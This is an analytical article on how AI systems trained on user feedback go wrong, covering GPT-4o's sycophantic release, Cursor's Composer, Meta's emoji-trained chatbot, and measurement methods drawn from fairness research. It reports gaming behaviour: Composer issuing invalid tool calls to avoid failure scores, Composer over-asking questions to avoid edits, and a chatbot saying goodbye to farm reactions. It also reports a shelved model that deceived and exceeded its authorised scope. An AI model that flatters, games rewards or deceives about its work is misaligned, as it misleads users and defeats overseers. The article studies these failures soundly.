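OpenAI's fixed test sets generally gave good results, and so did the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The company then tested these on some users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This process resembles best-of-$N$ selection, but with whole models instead of single answers. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, choosing the model that users prefer will tend to favor a more flattering one.

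The people who tested HH by talking to it were less happy. OpenAI writes that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's account is more critical of the company. Three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because the company had only a vague warning in OpenAI's account, but overruled a fairly specific one in the newspaper's.

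No test could measure the suspected problem in either case. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track overall progress.

OpenAI decided to launch HH because users in the A/B test had liked it. Willison considers this the biggest mistake, with good reason. The testers had complained that HH tried too hard to please, and a good result in a test based on user approval gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss that complaint.

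The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Vocal users complained right away. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. This change quickly reduced the problem without retraining. A full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

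The rollback fixed only part of the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

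The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update can't explain most of these, since it was fully live for only about three days. The cases show the harm that may result when a chatbot validates whatever users say, but they don't show how much of that tendency came from training on ratings.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

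After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as reasons to block a release. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

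The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a list of goals, one of which was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

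In September 2026, OpenAI gave the clearest public sign that a model's behaviour can now stop its release. The company had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says OpenAI scrapped the release over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that Jain described what the company saw as high levels of deception.

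This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI mostly tracked deception. The company already had tests for the relevant behaviour, since its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that same month, reported improvements in staying within authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment testing as part of moving from research to use by its own staff, before any public release.

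But the Astra decision tests only part of the promise. None of these reports links the fault to user feedback or says that users had tried the model and liked it. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a more obvious hazard than a chatbot that is too agreeable. The promise would be harder to keep if users preferred a model but a few testers disliked how it behaved, which is much closer to what happened in April 2025. So far there is no public example of OpenAI holding back a model in that situation.

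### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. In each cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from conversations with the current version and trains the model on users' reactions. It then tests the new version, using its own CursorBench among other tests, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues give a technical reason for the short cycle, which is that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. They expect data from older versions to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

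In an A/B test, the live training of Composer 1.5 increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. The company gives no sample sizes or starting rates. The first two measures also probably resemble the reward the model was trained on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

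The live training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad scores. One involved tool calls, the commands with which an agent reads files or runs programs. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the reward arithmetic is enough to explain it. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to scoring 0, so training shifts the model towards invalid calls. On a task it completes 80% of the time, a real attempt averages 0.6, so an invalid call has no advantage. Cursor fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as failures. In this example they would then score −1, so a real attempt would be better even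 on the hard task.

The other behaviour was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it did not publish the new formula.

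### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

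The GPT-4o case partly supports Jackson and colleagues. Users exposed the problem within days, but only by complaining after the release to everyone, whereas ratings and return visits in the A/B test had been favorable. Their argument depends, as they say themselves, on the reward capturing what users really want. With GPT-4o, the reward captured what users liked at the time, which included flattery.

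The difference between the products is probably how soon a bad answer causes the user trouble. A developer whose program won't run finds out in minutes and removes the edit. Someone told that a poor business plan is brilliant may not find out for a year, and may have clicked thumbs-up in the meantime. Cursor's reward would miss bugs that surface much later for the same reason. Even the clarifying questions don't fit the argument very well, because staff noticed them by watching a chart of the edit rate, and Cursor doesn't report that users complained.

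Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract more Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction, and combined its scores with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

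| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore said goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When a user typed gibberish, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

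Live users' reactions did not expose this hack. The version with the worst behaviour had by far the best result on the measure the test was meant to improve, and Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses themselves. The goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% rise in Love reactions. If saying "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised Love reactions by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which the researchers also observed. Whether that tone is an improvement or a milder form of the same fault depends on what one thinks the chatbot is for.

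Han and colleagues recommend the smaller weight, which kept about a third of the gain and avoided the repeated farewells. They suggest, but did not try, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They also propose using the Love reward model, together with other checks, to decide which models to release, which is more worrying. Its scores tracked the live reaction rate closely across ten earlier models, with a correlation of 0.95, so it predicts hearts well, whatever people's reasons for giving them. Valid refusals already scored badly on it, because users seldom like being refused, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

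Users are sometimes better at noticing a fault than at rating it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange verbal habit in ChatGPT to a reward the company had designed itself. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when such mentions had become much more common.

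Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that produced 2.5% of responses. On average, a Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as a response in any other style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, these words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training examples can form a feedback loop.

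OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to limit such mentions.

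## How far is this the same problem as unfairness in machine learning?

Research on fairness in machine learning mostly concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reviews several failures. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US criminal justice system, wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, according to the news organisation ProPublica. An algorithm for finding patients with high needs favoured white patients over Black patients because it measured need by the cost of people's health care.

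Research on fairness in machine learning usually aims for group fairness, which requires a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal across groups of people. Skewed preferences and unfair decisions often have the same causes, so much of what fairness researchers know about causes is useful here, but their remedies are harder to apply.

### Four kinds of bias

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts biases by the stage of development at which they arise. Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should follow, and it can occur even when the data are accurate. Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few examples from part of the population. Measurement bias comes from using a poor proxy for the quantity of interest. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data don't represent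 the people or situations the system will handle.

| Bias | Example from fairness | Counterpart in learned preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Credit records accurately show low incomes that result from past discrimination | Ratings accurately show that users like flattery |
| Representation | A speech recogniser learns from few recordings of non-native speakers | A small, self-selected minority of users leaves nearly all the ratings |
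| Measurement | The cost of care stands in for medical need | A heart emoji stands in for a good answer but often just marks a friendly goodbye |
| Evaluation | A public set of test photographs contains few people from some groups | A chatbot's release tests contain no conversations that would reveal flattery |

The type of bias affects the choice of remedy. Inviting a random sample of users to leave ratings would reduce representation bias but not historical bias. In the earlier medical example, a perfectly representative sample would still contain the 60% majority for flattery.

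### Five feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and finds five kinds of feedback loop, classified by which part of the process the system's decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Representation | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
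| Individual | The person | Historical | Repeated exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | Measurement | Recommended films fill a user's profile without changing the user's taste |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Representation and evaluation | Patrols find crime only where they go |
| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | Measurement | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

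Several feedback loops can operate at once. A lender's decision can affect who applies next time, applicants' finances and credit scores, whether they repay, and whether the lender ever finds out.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately in a recommender system that decided whether to show an item to 1,000 users from two groups. In the sampling loop, users left if they didn't get the recommendation, and the larger a group was, the more likely it was to supply their replacements. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the outcome loop, the recommendation made a click more likely. The system's estimates settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

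The feature loop reduced bias. At the start, the system's records understated one group's interest by 0.2 on average. Each round of recommendations produced new, accurate information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. This improvement depends on the new information being more accurate than the old. Thumbs-up clicks from users who believe a chatbot's false answer would not meet that condition.

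### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied the sampling loop mathematically. Developers usually train a model to make its average error small, and a small group contributes little to the average. If its members get poor results and leave, the next model learns from even fewer of them. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$. Then

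$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its members who stay, and $b_k$ is the number who newly join.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group join every round, and the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the system's error rate for that group. A group with a 20% error rate levels off at 5,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate at 2,000. A group with a 0% error rate never loses anyone, so after 500 rounds it has about 500,000 users. If the other group's error rate is still 50%, it supplies only 0.4% of the data.

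This can happen even if the groups start equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, a single model could serve two groups of equal size well. One group had slightly more data by chance, retraining favoured that group, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the other.

They also give a simpler example, in which the system must pick one number for two groups, one wanting −1 and the other +1. The fair compromise is 0, but it is unstable if people leave quickly enough when the number is far from what they want. If the system held its answer at 0.10 until the group sizes settled, then under their formula for leaving it would retrain to about 0.12, because the group that wants +1 would have become the larger one.

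Ratings could shift in the same way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like flattery and 40% don't. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second leave each round, and nobody joins, then after five rounds 72% of the remaining users would like flattery, and the developer would see approval rise.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. During training, their method ignores every example whose error is below a cutoff and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the error exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, an error of 1.5 counts as 0.25 and an error of 3 counts as 4, so the worst-served cases dominate training. The method limits the error of any group larger than a chosen minimum size, though the limit can be loose.

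They tested this on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants retyped tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. For African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers simulated the long-run effect from these survey answers, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would have stayed.

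### When a fair rule does harm later

A developer could instead require equal treatment in every round. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that this can harm the group it is meant to help. In their model of lending, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If the borrower repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

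$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

A loan therefore raises the expected score only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only when $p$ is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit would never make a loan that lowers the expected score, but it would refuse some loans that would raise it.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When they required the bank to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants, it made so many loans to Black applicants who were likely to default that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and the same rule no longer lowered the average. A different rule required equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and it did not lower the average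 in either case. But Liu and colleagues prove that each rule can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, so neither is always safer.

Their model covers one round of lending. It assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged and that the bank's estimates are right. If the bank underestimates how often a disadvantaged group repays, fairness rules become more likely to help.

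Later work has examined what happens to fair models after release. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change their own outcomes, cites two studies in which models trained to be fair became unfair once their decisions had changed the data. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer policy is better for both the lender and the applicants. Using similar credit data, they defined fairness as reducing the refusal rate of the group with the most refusals, and gave it a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective.

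They call a weight dominated if a higher one would turn out at least as well for both sides and better for one, once the loans have affected people's scores. A default again lowered a score by 150 points, but a refusal now lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, every weight below about 0.09 was dominated. That limit rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points, and to about 0.27 when it added 150. Accepting applicants just below the lender's break-even point costs it little, and those who repay come back as better customers.

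This result depends on the definition of fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues aimed for equal refusal rates instead, the policy partly achieved this by refusing more white applicants, and the lender's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness. The result also depends on how one measures the lender's success. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, a higher fairness weight made the lender's decisions more accurate while Black applicants' ability to repay declined, because people defaulted on loans they couldn't afford and the lender was then right to refuse them.

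### Pooling raters who disagree

Suresh and Guttag also describe aggregation bias, which arises when a developer treats distinct populations as one. Standard preference training risks this bias because, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) explains, it usually fits one reward model to everyone's pooled judgments.

Suppose 80% of raters choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose A only 5% of the time. The pooled rate is

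$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.57$$

The reward model therefore scores A about 0.28 points higher for every user, including the minority who nearly always reject it. The scores would be the same if every user were almost indifferent and chose A 57% of the time.

Training can then widen the gap. If the policy starts by giving each answer half the time, one round at $\beta = 1$ raises A's share to 57%. Ten rounds, each starting from the policy the previous one produced, raise it to 94%. With a separate reward model for each group, one round would give A to the majority 70% of the time and to the minority 5%.

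Majority voting discards even more information. If three randomly chosen raters compare A with B and the developer keeps only the winner, A wins 60% of the time instead of 57%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that voting hid minority judgments in a dataset in which three people classified each post, particularly on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper hypothesizes that reward models have the same problem. With only three raters per post, it couldn't distinguish a real difference in values from one person's misreading.

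*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons also don't show how strongly someone prefers an answer, or whether the preference reflects personal taste or a view about what is good for the public.

### Keeping the differences visible

The simplest remedy is to keep each person's ratings. Without them, nobody can later check whether an average combines the scores of two opposing groups. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing individual ratings and gives the example of HelpSteer2, a dataset that at first contained only the average of five people's scores and now includes each person's.

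*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two main ways to use such data. One is to learn separate rewards for groups or individuals. The other is to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score, which could distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

Most people leave too few ratings to train a reward model for each of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes methods that get around this by building everyone's reward from the same few components:

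$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, V_k(x,y)$$

Each $V_k$ is a scoring function that all users share, such as one for brevity or one for warmth, and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that person $n$ gives it. A few comparisons can be enough to estimate a person's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using personal reward models like these as a simulated jury whose membership can change over time.

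*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when developers handle disagreement among raters differently. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged chatbot responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, combining the same ratings in different ways.

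Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Averaging the ratings reduced it nearly as much, by 0.229, which suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding majority voting rather than from preserving disagreement. They measured toxicity, not whether minorities got answers they preferred, so their experiment doesn't test the main reason for keeping differences visible.

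Personalisation has its own risk. If a reward model learns what each user likes, training can produce a system that exploits users who reward harmful answers, as it did with the susceptible 2% of simulated users. Even if that doesn't happen, a user who likes flattery would get more of it.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Common fairness criteria can be incompatible even when everyone agrees on the groups and on what counts as a mistake. In this example, a bank approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

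| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but approved applicants are less likely to repay in group 2 than in group 1. The overall approval rates also differ, at 50% in group 1 and 32% in group 2. To raise the share of approved applicants who repay to 80% in group 2 while still approving 16 good applicants, the bank could approve only 4 of the 80 who would default. That is 5% of them, compared with 20% in group 1, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

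The conflict arises because repayment is more common in group 1. If a share $p$ of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share $a$ of them and a share $f$ of those who would default, the share of approved applicants who repay is

$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If two groups have the same $a$ and $f$, they get the same result only if $p$ is also equal or the bank makes no bad loans. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses research on using a system's influence over people to make $p$ equal, which would remove the conflict. But this changes the population to suit the criteria, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

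A chatbot that corrects users has the same problem. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experts each state a belief, and 50 of the beginners' beliefs and 20 of the experts' are false. If the chatbot objects to 80% of false beliefs and 20% of true ones, 80% of its objections to beginners are right, but only 50% of its objections to experts are. Experts might reasonably rate its objections lower than beginners do, and if the developer pools the ratings, training could make the chatbot correct beginners less often too.

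### Do fairness methods carry over?

Group fairness tests can miss a skew that affects every group equally. A chatbot that endorses the false beliefs of 76% of mistaken users in every group has equal error rates but is still very sycophantic. Auditors would have to compare its answers with the truth to find the fault.

In lending and medicine, a prediction can usually be checked against an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. An answer to a question about euthanasia or the limits of free speech may have no such outcome to check it against. In the example with answers A and B, the ratings alone can't show whether the minority is right, mistaken or has different values. If A is a false medical claim, the developer should side with the minority rather than give both views equal weight. If the question is a matter of taste, the developer could give each group the answer it prefers.

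It may also be unclear how to group people. Ali and colleagues found some differences between demographic groups. For example, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. But people in the same group also disagreed widely. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate reward model for women or for conservatives would therefore still combine the ratings of many people who disagree.

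There is still a good case for using some fairness methods. Hashimoto and colleagues' training method works without named groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how researchers can group raters by their patterns of choices instead of their demographics. A developer can report results separately for different kinds of users without deciding that the results must be equal. The classification of loops applies as well to a chatbot as to a bank, because it depends on what a decision changes and not on whether the decision is fair.

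The case against treating this as the same problem is strongest when a developer has to turn these findings into one model's behaviour. *Hidden Consensus* points out that a method can take account of diverse raters and still choose a single answer where several would be acceptable. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also questions how far a single model can reflect many different values. A developer who uses fairness constraints must still decide whose preferences should count, and the formula can hide that decision.

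On balance, methods for finding where bias enters carry over well, but rules that require equal results carry over only where developers can identify the relevant groups and check the answers. Methods that protect badly served users also need safeguards when they learn from live feedback because, as Hashimoto and colleagues warn, false data from an attacker can look like data from a minority group with high error. A method that gives such cases extra weight would also amplify a coordinated campaign like the one Microsoft blamed for Tay's tweets.

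## What should be measured while the system keeps learning?

A developer who looks for a skew in the same feedback that caused it probably won't find it. Suppose a chatbot's average rating $R$ reflects both the quality of its answers, $Q$, and a bias $B$, such as the users' taste for flattery. From one version to the next,

$$\Delta R = \Delta Q + \Delta B$$

If the rating rises, the answers may have improved, or the chatbot may have learned to flatter. More ratings of the same kind make the total more precise but can't separate the effect of better answers from that of flattery. A check that uses the same feedback as training shares its bias, so at least one measurement has to come from a different source. That measurement can have errors, as long as they don't rise and fall with the bias $B$. For example, expert graders who are too strict about punctuation would still be useful, provided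 flattery doesn't sway them.

In the earlier worked example, raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and five rounds of training raised agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 76%. If the same raters compared the new version with the original on those prompts, they would prefer the new one about 55% of the time. Their ratings would show an improvement, although the share of correct answers fell from 70% to 24%.

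### Testing the principle

Lending is a good test case because researchers can simulate applicants whose true outcomes they know. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) compared two lenders that retrained on the loans they had approved. One started with representative data. The other's first dataset contained no repaid loans from a group that made up 15% of applicants, so it rejected everyone in that group in every round and never found out that some would have repaid.

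The researchers scored each model by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one. On the data each lender had collected, the flawed model looked slightly better, at 0.811 against 0.795. On an unbiased sample it was much worse, at 0.660 against 0.756.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap in a simulation. When a credit model was tested on previously accepted borrowers, 1.4% of the loans it approved appeared likely to go bad, but among new applicants the share was 21%. Fairness measures have the same weakness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes don't guarantee fair decisions.

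Kozodoi and colleagues also came close to a counterexample. Their method adds rejected applicants to the test and draws their missing outcomes at random from estimated probabilities, such as the current model's own predictions. It averages the results over many draws. On real micro-loans, the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, even though the method used no actual outcomes for rejected applicants. But the researchers could check this only because the lender had approved some loans at random. In the simulation, the method still had a typical error of 9 points.

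### Incoming feedback

The easiest measurements to collect describe the feedback itself: what share of conversations get a rating, which users leave ratings, how many ratings are positive, and how consistent the raters are. A team can check these hourly from product logs, but small samples limit their precision. At the 0.6% rating rate in the Google study, 10,000 turns of conversation yield about 60 ratings. If 80% of those are positive, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

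Logs don't record the opinions of people who never rate answers, so the team also needs a short survey of randomly chosen users. To measure consistency, the team can show raters the same pair of answers twice, some weeks apart and with the order reversed, and count how often they make the same choice. Inconsistent choices suggest random error, but consistency doesn't rule out bias, since raters who all like flattery will agree with each other and with their own earlier choices.

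Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one kind of shared bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on paid raters. Suppose a fifth of all comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose a soothing answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the soothing answer, a reward difference of about 0.12 points. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same workforce would not expose the error.

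Hiring more people under the same conditions also adds less information than it seems to. If raters work in groups of $n$ and their judgments within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among such raters.

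Only companies can carry out one part of the audit, because it needs records of individual raters. With these, companies can check whether raters' choices drift with hours worked, breaks and recent exposure to distressing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Outsiders can carry out the other part, which tests a model on 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. Software then measures features of the responses, such as how early they validate the user's feelings and how often they do so compared with suggesting a next step.

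Nobody has yet tested the audit on data. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and would establish only whether the measures are reliable and whether they vary with the type of prompt. Even a clear pattern in the responses would not show that raters' strain had caused it.

The design of a feedback form also affects what its results mean. After the product inspection described earlier, Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay employees evaluate existing forms and 13 eBay users try a clickable mock-up of a new one. Some users took the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a vote on the answer, and others as a vote on the whole feature. When the imagined problem was serious, some skipped the buttons and looked for a reporting menu or customer support, so a count of thumbs-down clicks probably understates serious harm. Some existing products collected both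 praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on mobile, so their measured approval could fall just because users switched to their phones.

Frik and colleagues recommend putting labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, followed by six to eight optional categories and a text box. They would keep categories for bias and harm even if users rarely choose them. They would also word these categories plainly, since some participants didn't see how "stereotyping or bias" could apply to a shopping assistant. They also suggest collecting background information about respondents to help correct for an unrepresentative sample.

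The advice is plausible, but the study tested the new form's usability, not whether it produces more representative ratings. All 13 users were eBay customers aged 36 to 70. eBay funded two of the researchers, employed the other two and reviewed the manuscript, although the outside researchers ran the user tests.

### The reward model

A team can also measure what the reward model has learned before the policy trains on it. To do this, it writes matched pairs, which are answers to the same prompt that differ in one trait, and measures the gap in reward between the two answers. The team can score the pairs in minutes after every update of the reward model.

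Matching the answers is the difficult part, because answers that agree with the user may also sound warmer, as in the experiments on public reward models. Writing four versions of each answer, one for each combination of agreement and warmth, separates the two traits. The scores below are invented.

| | Warm tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false belief | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Corrects the false belief | 1.0 | 0.5 |

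Agreement adds 0.2 points in either tone, and warmth adds 0.5 whether or not the answer agrees. Someone who compared only the warm, agreeing answer with the neutral correction would find a gap of 0.7 points and attribute all of it to agreement.

Matched pairs can reveal only traits that somebody thought to test. OpenAI would have had no reason to write pairs with and without goblins. Matched pairs also can't show how the policy will generalise. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic even though its training comparisons did not favour agreement. A team therefore has to test the policy's behaviour directly.

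### Building a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of test cases that the team uses to measure every version of the model, with results judged independently of the live feedback. The team usually measures a rate, such as how often the model endorses a false belief. Good scores mean little if the cases don't test for the problem, as OpenAI found when its test sets missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

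To build a test set, the team can draw prompts at random from all conversations, with users' permission and personal details removed. Drawing only from rated conversations would bring back the bias in who leaves ratings. The team then adds cases that are important but rare in the logs. Each false belief needs a matching true one, so that a model can't do well by contradicting everyone. Some cases should include pushback over several turns, and some should include user profiles, because the model trained on simulated users gave harmful answers only to the susceptible ones. The team grades the answers against checkable facts or has them graded by specialists who haven't seen the users' ratings. An AI judge is cheaper, but it may share the bias of the model it's grading if both learned from similar ratings.

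The team should compare each version with a fixed early one, because one day's change is too small to see. In the example with a 60% preference for agreement, suppose a day of training applies one hundredth of the earlier optimisation pressure ($\beta = 0.01$). Agreement then rises from 30% to about 30.09%. With 2,000 prompts, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the daily change is too small for this test to detect. After 100 days, agreement reaches 39%, and the same test could detect the difference from the first version.

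A reference set becomes less reliable when facts change, users start asking about other things, or the test cases end up in the training data. It also loses its independence when the team uses it to choose between versions, and doing so repeatedly is in effect training on the test. If the team tests 20 equally good versions on 2,000 prompts, luck alone will make the top scorer look nearly two points better than it is.

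One remedy is to hide part of the test set from the training team and have someone outside the team run it once a month. If scores improve on the open part but not on the hidden part, the open part is no longer a fair test. The team can also replace a tenth of the cases each month. It should run the new cases on the saved early version of the model as well, so that a change in the cases isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

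Even a fresh set covers only the situations its builders included, and it measures answers, not what happens to the people who follow them.

### Later outcomes and random decisions

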